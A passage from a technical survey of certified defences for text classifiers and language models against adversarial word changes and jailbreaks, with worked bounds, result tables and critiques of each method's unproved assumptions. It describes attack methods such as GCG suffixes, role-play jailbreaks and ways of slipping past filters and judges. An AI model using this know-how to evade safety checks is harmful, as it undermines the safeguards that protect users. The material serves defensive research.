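The defence replaces each word $w$ with a random word from a noise set $P_w$. This set contains up to $K = 100$ words that a chain of synonyms connects to $w$. Suppose "good" and "great" have noise sets of 100 words each and share 95 of them. Then 95% of the random replacements for one word could equally have come from the other. Let $q_w$ be the smallest such overlap between $w$ and any of its synonyms. For a text $w_1, \dots, w_h$, no attack can change any label's share of the votes by more than

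$$q = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{h} q_{w_i}.$$

The label is certain to stay the same if its lead over the runner-up exceeds $2q$. If ten words have an overlap of 0.99 and the rest have complete overlap, $q$ is 0.096 and the lead must exceed 0.19. If 200 words have an overlap of 0.99, $q$ is 0.87 and the lead would have to exceed 1.73, which is impossible because even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1.

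A long review can therefore earn a certificate only if most of its words have complete overlap. This happens whenever a chain of synonyms connects fewer than $K$ words, because they then all have the same noise set. Larger noise sets make this more likely but also distort the text more. On IMDB film reviews, a convolutional classifier had these results:

| Maximum size of noise set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
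|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

The best earlier method, which propagated intervals through the network, certified 79.7% of the IMDB reviews. Smoothing's lead was wider on Amazon reviews, where it certified 24.9% and the interval method certified 14.0%. Smoothing also works with models too large for interval bounds, and with BERT it certified 87.4% on IMDB. An ordinary BERT classified 91% of the unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% when attacked with TextFooler.

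### Random masking

Defenders rarely know which synonyms an attacker will use. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents RanMASK, a 2021 method that hides words instead of replacing them. RanMASK keeps $k$ randomly chosen words of an $h$-word text and puts a blank marker in place of each of the others. This suits BERT and its relative RoBERTa, which learned to fill in such blanks during pretraining.

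Counting is enough to derive the certificate. Suppose the defence keeps 10 words out of 100, and an attacker has replaced 2. There are $\binom{100}{10}$ ways to choose the kept words, and $\binom{98}{10}$ of them avoid both replacements. The share of copies with no changed word is

$$\frac{\binom{98}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = \frac{90 \times 89}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.81.$$

Those copies look exactly as they would have without the attack, so their votes stay the same. The attacker can influence only the other 19%. For $d$ changed words, each label's share of the votes can move by at most

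$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}.$$

If label A has a share $p_A$ of the votes and $p_A - \Delta > \tfrac12$, A still has a majority after the attack. The certified number of words is the largest $d$ for which this holds. For $h = 100$ and $k = 10$, the requirements are:

| Words changed | Copies with no changed word | Largest possible loss of votes | Share of votes A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
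| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | over 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 19.1% | over 69.1% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 27.3% | over 77.3% |
| 4 | 65.2% | 34.8% | over 84.8% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 41.6% | over 91.6% |
| 6 | 52.2% | 47.8% | over 97.8% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 53.3% | impossible |

If 90% of the votes for a text go to A, the prediction is certified against up to four changed words. In practice, the defence estimates $p_A$ from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound, as in Gaussian smoothing. Keeping only 5 words in 100 would raise the limit for a unanimous vote from six changed words to twelve, but the classifier would then have to classify the text from those five words. The proof doesn't depend on what the new words are, so it covers misspellings and unrelated words as well as synonyms.

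### A tighter bound with an unproved step

RanMASK's published certificates use a tighter bound. Label A can lose only votes it already had, so if $\beta$ is the share of A votes among copies that contain at least one of the changed words, A's loss is at most $\beta\Delta$. The bound is correct, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated $\beta$ for randomly chosen positions, found that it was close to $p_A$, and used $p_A$ instead.

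An attacker can target the words that the classifier relies on most. In the example with 100 words and $p_A = 0.9$, the tighter bound certifies five changed words, because $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.416 = 0.53$. But if every copy containing any of the attacker's five words had voted for A, then $\beta$ is 1, and A's share can fall to $0.9 - 0.416 = 0.48$. The published certificates are therefore guaranteed only if the attacker's choice is no worse than a typical one. Setting $\beta = 1$ restores the unconditional counting bound. *MaskPure* (2024), a later masking defence, approximates $\beta$ in the same way as the published certificates.

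With RoBERTa as the base classifier, the results also depended on the task. On AG News, a set of short news items in four categories, the classifier had 91.1% accuracy and a median certificate of five words when 90% of the words were masked, so certified accuracy at five words was at least 50%. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the median never exceeded two words. Reaching two required masking 70% of the words, which lowered accuracy to 83.3%, from 92.4% at 30% masking. News items usually contain several words that reveal the topic, but a review sentence's sentiment may depend on a single word such as "love", which most copies lose if the defence masks more than half the text.

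Accuracy under attack can be a misleading measure of these defences. On AG News, a BERT classifier kept 68.6% accuracy under TextFooler with 5% of the words masked and 51.9% with 90% masked, even though masking 5% certifies robustness to almost no word changes. TextFooler relies on changes in the classifier's confidence, and the vote count hardly changes when nearly all the masked copies of a text get the same label. The lighter masking had mostly hidden the information the attack needed. When the defence averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy fell to 13.2% with 5% masked and to 47.3% with 90% masked.

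Masking has since spread beyond classification, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank texts.

### Random deletion

A masking certificate covers only texts of the same length as the original, so it does not cover a text with even one inserted word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) delete words instead of masking them, adapting a method that some of them had developed for detecting malware. They delete each word independently with probability $p$ and leave no blanks in the remaining text.

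Suppose $p = 0.9$ and an attacker inserts one word. In 90% of the copies the defence deletes that word, and the rest of the text is then an ordinary random copy of the original. If the attacker removes a word, the same argument works in reverse. A replacement has no effect when the defence deletes the word in that position. After $r$ edits of any kind, at least a share $p^r$ of the copies can be matched with identical copies of the original, so each label's share changes by at most $1 - p^r$. The label is safe if its lead exceeds twice that amount, which gives a certified edit distance of

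$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln\!\big(1 - (p_A - p_B)/2\big)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

where $p_B$ is the runner-up's share and the brackets mean rounding down. If the vote is 90% to 10%, the fraction is 4.8 and the certificate covers four edits.

Huang and colleagues compared deletion with their own runs of RanMASK, using RoBERTa for both. Besides AG News and IMDB, they tested a spam filter and two detectors of unreliable or satirical news. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the median certificate. The masking certificates count replaced words only, while the deletion certificates also count inserted and removed words.

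| Dataset | Average words | No defence | 90% masked | 90% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 92.4%, 4 words | 91.7%, 3 edits | 25.1%, 0 edits |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 words | 88.3%, 2 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 words | 97.8%, 6 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 words | 98.3%, 6 edits | 86.9%, 19 edits |
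| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1%, 4 words | 93.2%, 5 edits | 85.8%, 16 edits |

Deletion did at least as well as masking on the four sets of longer texts, although its certificates cover more kinds of change. For the satirical news, it certified up to $10^{10}$ times as many altered texts at the same accuracy. Masking did better on short news items, perhaps because its blanks preserve the text's length and word positions. Deletion was about three times faster. Both methods used 95% confidence, so each certificate may have up to a 5% chance of being wrong through unlucky sampling. The usual figure for images is 0.1%.

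An earlier method, *Text-CRS* (2023), also covers some insertions and deletions. It gives closer synonyms a higher probability instead of assuming that all synonyms are equally likely. But Huang and colleagues calculate that, in terms of edit distance, its certificates cover zero edits for any text longer than two words.

Edit-distance certificates can be computed without sampling. Brau and colleagues' definition of a Lipschitz constant requires only a distance between inputs and a distance between outputs, so edit distance can replace the $\ell_2$ norm. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher use this approach in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). They bound how much one edit can change a convolutional classifier's scores, which gives a deterministic certificate from a single run of the network. Their method does not cover transformers.

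### CluCERT and large language models

A defender can also smooth a commercial language model that returns labels. But Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that smoothing takes many model runs per prompt and mostly suits classification. Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so a majority vote is hard to define.

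In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce computation and certify predictions against more changed words. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The defence makes copies of the shortened text, masking random positions and filling them with synonyms from a dictionary and from lists of words with similar vectors. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group, to discard those whose meaning seems to have drifted. The language model then classifies the remaining copies.

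With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per text, CluCERT certified an average of 3.51 changed words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, compared with 2.78 and 1.24 for RanMASK. Without the filter, CluCERT's averages were 3.38 and 1.51, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words.

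The proof doesn't cover the filter. The counting bound limits how far an attack can change the votes of all the copies, but the algorithm computes the certificate from the votes that remain after filtering, and an attack can also change which copies remain. Suppose the largest group has 500 of 1,000 copies, with 450 votes for A and 50 for B, and another group has 400 copies that all vote for B. After filtering, A leads by 90% to 10%, enough to certify two changed words in the earlier example. Those two words affect about 190 copies. If 190 copies that vote for A move from the first group to the second, the second becomes the largest, with 400 votes for B and 190 for A, and the label changes to B even though no copy has changed its vote.

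Wang and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that the filter enlarges the certificate, assuming that filtering increases the correct label's share. The theorem does not cover how the filter treats the attacked text. Their bound also includes a factor $\gamma$ for the worst effect of a changed word on the classifier's answer. They replace $\gamma$ with the estimated vote share, much as RanMASK does with $\beta$, and acknowledge that this requires an independence assumption.

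Synonym replacement and shortening the text also weaken the guarantee. The counting argument holds only if a masked copy is the same whatever word the mask hides, but a dictionary can supply synonyms only for a known word. If the defence looks up the hidden word, an attacker who changes it also changes the replacement. The certificate also counts changes to the shortened text, yet changing one word in the original could lead the language model to keep a different set of words. CluCERT's certificates are therefore conditional on several unproved assumptions, and its reported gains over RanMASK are not gains in proven robustness.

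### Meaning and rewritten sentences

A synonym table models meaning poorly. It lists the same replacements for a word in every context, although "light" has different synonyms in "a light meal" and "a light room". It also leaves out many replacements an attacker could use, such as misspellings and the candidates that BERT-Attack generates. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with replacements outside the table to future work, so their result of 87.4% on IMDB applies only to attackers who stay within the table.

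Certificates based on masking or deletion cover every replacement, including those that ought to change the label. If an attacker turns "a wonderful film" into "a dreadful film", a certificate for one changed word guarantees that the classifier will still call the review positive. Small certificates on sentiment tasks are therefore partly a sign that the classifier responds to the right words. Larger certificates make more sense for spam or unreliable news, where the evidence is usually spread over the whole text.

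Even there, the certificates don't cover a thorough rewrite. Six edits are under 3% of an average message in the spam dataset, and a paraphrase can replace most of the words without changing the meaning. The largest median in the table, 25 edits, is about 11% of a message and comes with a 14-percentage-point drop in the filter's accuracy. Attacks on these classifiers often exceed the certified number of changes. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that the MAYA attack reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%. This is consistent with the median certificate of five words, which gives no guarantee once an attacker changes more than that.

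## Certified defences against jailbreaks

Open-ended replies are hard to put to a majority vote, so certified defences against jailbreaks reduce the problem to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether a reply complies with a harmful request. A filter answers the first question and a judge answers the second, and both are usually language models. The guarantee applies to their answers, even when those answers are wrong.

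### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request but leaves the request itself intact. In the simplest case, the perturbation set is every suffix of up to $d$ tokens. Their defence, erase-and-check, works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
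3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions, and safe otherwise.

If the filter flags a request $P$, erase-and-check must also flag $P$ followed by any suffix of up to $d$ tokens, because one of the shortened versions it checks is exactly $P$. For example, if an attacker adds 7 tokens to a 16-token request, erasing the last seven tokens recovers the request. This holds whatever the added tokens are and however the attacker found them. With $d = 20$, the defence needs 21 filter calls, one for the whole prompt and 20 for the shortened versions, although Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of that length.

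Certified accuracy is therefore the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter flags, so measuring it requires no attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench. Llama 2, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small transformer that they trained on 400 of the requests and on harmless prompts, flagged all of the remaining 120.

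The certified accuracies are therefore 92% for Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, for every $d$. The 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed have no guarantee. DistilBERT was tested on requests much like those in its training set, so an attacker might get past it by wording a request in an unfamiliar way, without adding any tokens.

The guarantee is still valuable because the filter alone is easy to fool. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter with a version of GCG, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero. Erase-and-check would catch all of those prompts, because the original request is one of the versions it checks.

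A single flagged version is enough to flag the prompt because attackers want harmful prompts to look safe and have little reason to make safe prompts look harmful. A majority vote over the same 21 versions could certify suffixes of at most 10 tokens, because most versions would still contain part of a longer suffix.

### The cost of insertions and false alarms

If the attacker can add tokens elsewhere in the prompt, the defence has to check many more versions. These are the counts for a 36-token prompt, which could be a 16-token request with 20 added tokens:

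| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

Checking a 1,000-token prompt for even a single block requires 19,811 calls to the filter. In tests on harmless prompts averaging 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds to check for a block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to check for six scattered tokens. Most of this delay affects ordinary users, because the procedure can stop as soon as the filter flags something but has to check every version of a harmless prompt.

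More checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. For example, "How do I shoot a portrait?" looks more harmful without its last words. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, it would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 41% with 531.

Real errors overlap more than that. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to recognise shortened harmless prompts as safe. It labelled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly for both suffixes and single blocks. Llama 2 labelled 97% correctly for suffixes of up to 20 tokens but did worse on blocks, which Kumar and colleagues tested only up to 12 tokens. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, which were short questions about subjects such as solar energy and Marie Curie. A filter would probably raise more false alarms on real questions about medicines or computer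 security.

Two faster variants lack the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, detected more than 90% of GCG prompts. The other, which repeatedly erases the token whose removal most increases the filter's "harmful" score, detected over 94% after nine rounds. The first variant checks the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so most of its success depends on the filter also flagging versions close to the original, which the proof does not guarantee.

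### SmoothLLM and the k-instability assumption

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that GCG suffixes usually stop working when a few of their characters change. They built a defence on this weakness:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change $q$% of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's reply to every copy.
3. Have a judge decide which replies are jailbroken.
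4. If more than half are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the others.

(A defender who trusted the judge could refuse in the first case instead.) Suppose each copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$. The copies get independent random changes, so the probability that the whole defence succeeds is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

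With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.7$, the terms from five to ten successes add up to 0.953, so the defence works about 95% of the time even though each copy works only 70% of the time. Five-to-five ties count as successes because, under the rule, an attack succeeds only if more than half the replies are jailbroken. If ties counted as failures, the figure would be 85%.

Voting helps only if $\alpha$ is high enough. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a vote over ten copies succeeds 37% of the time, and a vote over twenty succeeds only 24% of the time.

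The formula is sound for a known $\alpha$, but nobody knows $\alpha$ for an attack they haven't seen. Robey and colleagues therefore make what they call a simplifying assumption. A suffix is $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed, and succeeds otherwise. Then $\alpha$ is the probability that at least $k$ of the random changes land in the suffix. If the prompt has $m$ characters, $s$ of them in the suffix, and the defence changes $c$,

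$$\alpha \approx 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{s}{j}\binom{m-s}{c-j} \Big/ \binom{m}{c},$$

where the sum is the probability that fewer than $k$ changes land in the suffix.

The table applies this to a prompt of 168 characters with a 95-character suffix, the average lengths in their attacks on Llama 2. It also allows for the 1% chance that a random character matches the one it replaces.

| $k$ | Characters changed | One copy defeats the attack | Ten copies defeat it |
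|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 (5%) | 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 16 (10%) | 99% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 8 (5%) | 0.8% | almost never |
| 8 | 16 (10%) | 78% | 99% |

A small change in $k$ or $q$ can therefore take the guarantee from nearly worthless to nearly perfect, and the attacker has some influence over $k$. A suffix that still works after many character changes would have a large $k$, and one that sometimes works however many characters are changed would have no $k$. The definition of $k$ also considers changes only to the suffix, whereas SmoothLLM alters characters throughout the prompt, including the request. SmoothLLM's certificate therefore holds only under an assumption about the attack.

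SmoothLLM worked well against the attacks it was tested on. GCG succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna and about 51% of the time on undefended Llama 2. With random character replacements and more than six copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. Even two copies with 10% of the characters replaced reduced them to 13.9% and 3.1%, partly because a tie counted as a failed attack, so both replies had to be jailbroken for the attack to succeed. Suffixes optimised against a differentiable stand-in for the defence did no better than ordinary ones.

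SmoothLLM needs $N$ replies per prompt, and changing characters in the prompt makes ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Llama 2 and Vicuna also often responded to badly garbled prompts by saying that the question was a series of unrelated words, which some judges wrongly count as a jailbreak.

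To recover the lost accuracy, Robey and colleagues suggest answering the undamaged prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that this restored performance on an instruction-following test without weakening the defence. Taken literally, though, the rule means the model would also answer the attacker's original prompt after a successful vote, so the certificate doesn't apply to this variant.

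### An assumption fitted to observed attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, a reply from that November, argue that $k$-instability rarely holds. They changed characters in attacks on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that success rates faded gradually instead of dropping to zero at some $k$. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the rate after $k$ changes was approximately

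$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3%. They call the original assumption overly conservative, but above $k$ it is too optimistic, since it assumes that no altered attack succeeds.

Their replacement has two parameters. A suffix is $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if a copy with at least $k$ changed suffix characters is jailbroken with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ removes the altered attacks that still succeed, as the original assumption does. If $X$ is the number of changed characters in the suffix, then

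$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{P}[X \ge k].$$

In their example, an organisation accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the fitted curve falls below that level at $k = 6$. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters alters at least six in the suffix 97.8% of the time. This gives $\alpha \ge 0.95 \times 0.978 \approx 0.93$. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee. By their formula, two would give 99.5%, again because ties count as successes.

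That figure depends on a step the theorem doesn't justify. $\varepsilon$ is defined for a single suffix, but the fitted curve averages over many attacks. Suppose 95 suffixes in 100 always fail after six changes and the other five always survive. The average success rate is 5%, so the organisation would set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and expect ten copies to stop nearly every attack. But the five resistant suffixes would get past any number of copies. Voting averages out the random changes to one prompt but not the differences between prompts, and an attacker will look for resistant suffixes.

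Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curves may not apply to other attacks or models, and that they tested only models of this size. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defence's responses. The new assumption matches the observed attacks better than $k$-instability does, but the certificate still depends on future attacks resembling past ones.

### Masking tokens after noise-augmented training

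Masking can avoid assumptions about how an attack responds to noise. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (February 2026), Cheng, Yang and colleagues hide a random selection of the user's tokens by blocking attention to them, but keep the system prompt and chat template. The model labels each masked copy of the prompt as one to refuse or answer, and the defence follows the majority label. Most models do badly with so many tokens hidden, so Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune theirs, Llama-3-8B, to respond correctly to masked safety-related prompts.

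The certificate uses the same counting argument as RanMASK. If the attacker replaces $r$ tokens and a share $\rho$ of the masked copies contains none of them, the top label's lead must exceed $2(1-\rho)$ for the certificate to hold. The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use a much weaker one, requiring only a lead above $1 - 2\rho$.

The weaker condition is wrong. Suppose the defence keeps 70 of 100 tokens and the vote is 75% to 25% in favour of refusing. One replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, so $\rho = 0.3$ and the theorem requires a lead of only 0.4. The actual lead is 0.5, so the theorem certifies the refusal. But if the replacement changes the model's answer in every copy that contains it, the share for refusing can fall to 5%.

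The next table compares the reported median radii with the largest radii that the proof's condition allows when the defence keeps exactly the stated share of tokens. MMLU is a general-knowledge test.

| Tokens kept | Accuracy on MMLU | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 tokens | 1 token |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 tokens | 0 tokens |

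Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, but the proof certifies no replacements at that setting. Even the weaker condition can't produce the reported radii there. With 100,000 copies, a unanimous vote would certify at most seven replaced tokens, yet the reported median radius is eight and the average on GCG prompts is 14.6.

The training and masking may still be a good empirical defence. At the 70% setting, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The certificates used 100,000 masked copies per prompt, and the full set of certification experiments took about 450 GPU-hours. The reported response time of 1.95 seconds must be for far fewer copies.

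With the correct condition, this method would give a certificate that requires no assumption about how masking affects the attack. But the certificate would cover only a few replaced tokens, and only if the model could recognise harmful requests from a small part of the text. It also wouldn't cover an added suffix, because the method compares prompts of equal length.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

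Another way to keep prompts readable is to repair them after adding noise, as a denoiser does for images. *SmoothLLM* had suggested paraphrasing prompts instead of altering their characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) did this with meaning-preserving rewrites and trained a small network to choose among them.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines the two ideas. The defence randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy, for instance by correcting its spelling, summarising it or translating it. The model replies to the repaired copies, and a judge labels each reply as accepting or refusing the request. If most replies are labelled as accepting, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the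 refusals.

They prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if each copy leads to a refusal with probability

$$\alpha \ge \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.887. The paper calls this bound tight, but the exact binomial formula gives a minimum of only about 0.70. The theorem applies to any defence that votes this way, including SmoothLLM, because it does not depend on how the copies are made.

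It also doesn't show that a given attack meets the condition. To connect $\alpha$ with the amount of noise $q$, Lin and colleagues assume that

$$\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$$

and call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, whereas this inequality requires the refusal rate to rise by at least a certain amount. An attack that survives both the damage and the repair would violate it, and nothing in the proof rules out such an attack.

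Their argument that repair helps is also informal. They reason that repairing a copy changes the prompt further, so the defence needs less initial noise. But a spelling correction may undo the noise. They expect this to be rare because the noise affects a few words while the repair rewrites the whole prompt.

Lin and colleagues report that, in experiments, their defence beats earlier ones at both refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones, even when the attacker adapts to it. Each copy needs a repair and a reply, so ten copies need ten repairs and ten replies.

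### Smoothing the image in a vision-language model

The standard Gaussian certificate can be applied to image inputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, leaves the text unchanged and uses a second model to judge whether each reply is harmful. Together, the vision-language model and the judge form a classifier with two labels. Let $\bar q$ be a lower confidence bound on the share of replies judged harmless. If $\bar q > 1/2$, no change to the image with $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\bar q)$ can alter the majority verdict.

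The same method can certify other outputs if they can be sorted into classes. A robot's commands already belong to a small set, and a language model can group free-form answers that mean the same thing.

So far the guarantee concerns only the judge's verdict. To extend it to whether the replies really are harmless, Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge has the same error rate $\varepsilon$ in both directions. If the true share of harmless replies is $p$, the judge reports a share of

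$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the true share is 0.944, so the judge's errors made the vote look closer than it was. Whenever $\bar q$ is above one half and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the uncorrected radius provably remains valid, even if $\varepsilon$ is unknown.

This depends on the judge's errors being symmetric. Suppose 55% of the replies are harmful, and the judge misses 30% of those but never flags a harmless one. It then labels $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.3 = 61.5\%$ of the replies harmless. The method could therefore certify "harmless" when most replies are harmful, even though the judge is wrong on only 16.5% of them all. An attacker could cause this by producing harmful replies that the judge tends to miss.

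Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and Gemma 2 as the judge, using an earlier study's jailbreak image and harmful requests. At least one request could not be certified because most of the replies were harmful. They also estimated how much of the ideal radius remains when the defence uses only $n$ noisy copies:

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z$ is about 3.3 for 99.9% confidence. The formula gives 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. In the tests, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000, close to the predicted ratio. The copies can run in parallel, so on four A100 GPUs, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000.

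The certified radii are small for an attack on images. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only 0.75, which on a 224 by 224 image covers a uniform change of about 0.5/255 per value. With 10,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is 1.6, or about 1/255 per value. The certificate also applies to one fixed text prompt, so it does not cover an attacker who also changes the wording.

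### The assumptions compared

The table gives the conditions under which each certificate shows that a harmful request is caught or refused. For noise-augmented alignment, it uses the condition from the proof instead of the one in the theorem.

| Defence | Assumption about the attack | Assumption about the filter or judge | Assumption about the model | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Adds at most $d$ tokens to an intact request | Flags the unaltered request | None | 21 filter calls for suffixes of up to 20 tokens |
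| SmoothLLM | Always fails once $k$ suffix characters change | Judges replies correctly | None beyond how it responds to the altered attack | $N$ replies, typically up to 20 |
| SmoothLLM with fitted $(k, \varepsilon)$ | Fails after $k$ changes at least as often as past attacks did on average | Judges replies correctly | Responds like the models used for the fit | $N$ replies; 10 in the example |
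| Noise-augmented alignment | Replaces at most $r$ user tokens | Labels refusals correctly | None; sampling measures its lead on masked copies | 100,000 masked copies |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | Fails on each repaired copy with at least the required probability | Labels refusals correctly | Refuses more often as noise increases | $N$ repairs and $N$ replies |
| Vision-language smoothing | Changes only the image, within an $\ell_2$ radius | Is wrong equally often in both directions, and less than half the time | None; sampling measures its replies to noisy images | 100 to 10,000 replies |

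## Where certificates fall short in practice

Certificates against jailbreaks mostly cover limited additions or changes to a harmful request. Many jailbreaks that people share online are instead fluent stories or role-plays with the request written into the text, so a defence has no separate string to damage or remove.

### Fluent prompts with nothing to erase

In their August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy gathered 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources, adding some of their own. They sent them to six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without published defences, and collected 13,800 records. A safeguard model judged the replies, and three people checked a sample of its verdicts. The table shows attack success rates for four of the defences. Self-denoised smoothing masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the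 gaps, while semantic smoothing rewords the prompt. Neither has a certificate against jailbreaks.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
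| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

On average, erase-and-check barely reduced the number of successful attacks, from 80 to 79 in 600 attempts. The audit tried erasing up to 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens, and the success rate was the same at each limit. For any given prompt, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe, so erasing text never revealed a plainer request. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that added tokens can't hide a request the filter would otherwise flag. In a role-play, the whole prompt is the request, so erasing parts of it doesn't help the filter recognise it.

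SmoothLLM's certificate is equally uninformative here, because changing a few characters doesn't change what a story means. On Phi-4, the defence seemed to do harm. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the character noise left the story intact but disturbed the surface wording that triggers the model's refusals. The increase from 24% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.03, not corrected for the study's 30 comparisons. If no defence had any effect, about one result that strong would be expected by chance.

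The erase-and-check results are another reason for caution. The attack success rate against DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% behind the filter, nearly as large a change as Phi-4's under SmoothLLM. A filter can't make a model comply with a prompt, so the rise must come from random variation between runs or some difference in procedure. The paper also counts 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was unsafe, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that flags a prompt if any version looks harmful. The audit's implementation may therefore differ from the published defence.

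The study is a preprint. It did not adapt its prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker might do better. Its main result doesn't depend on the doubtful details. None of these defences gave consistent protection against fluent prompts, whereas four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence. A perplexity detector, which looks for improbable text, flagged nothing in 3,000 tests. Its designers had warned that it would miss prompts written by people.

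### Rounding errors in the certified radius

Rounding can make a certificate wrong even for an attack that stays inside the perturbation set. The proofs use real numbers, but computers round each number to a limited number of digits. Suppose a program keeps three digits, and the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary is 2/3. The program reports a certified radius of 0.667. A change of size 0.6669 is within that radius but can flip the label.

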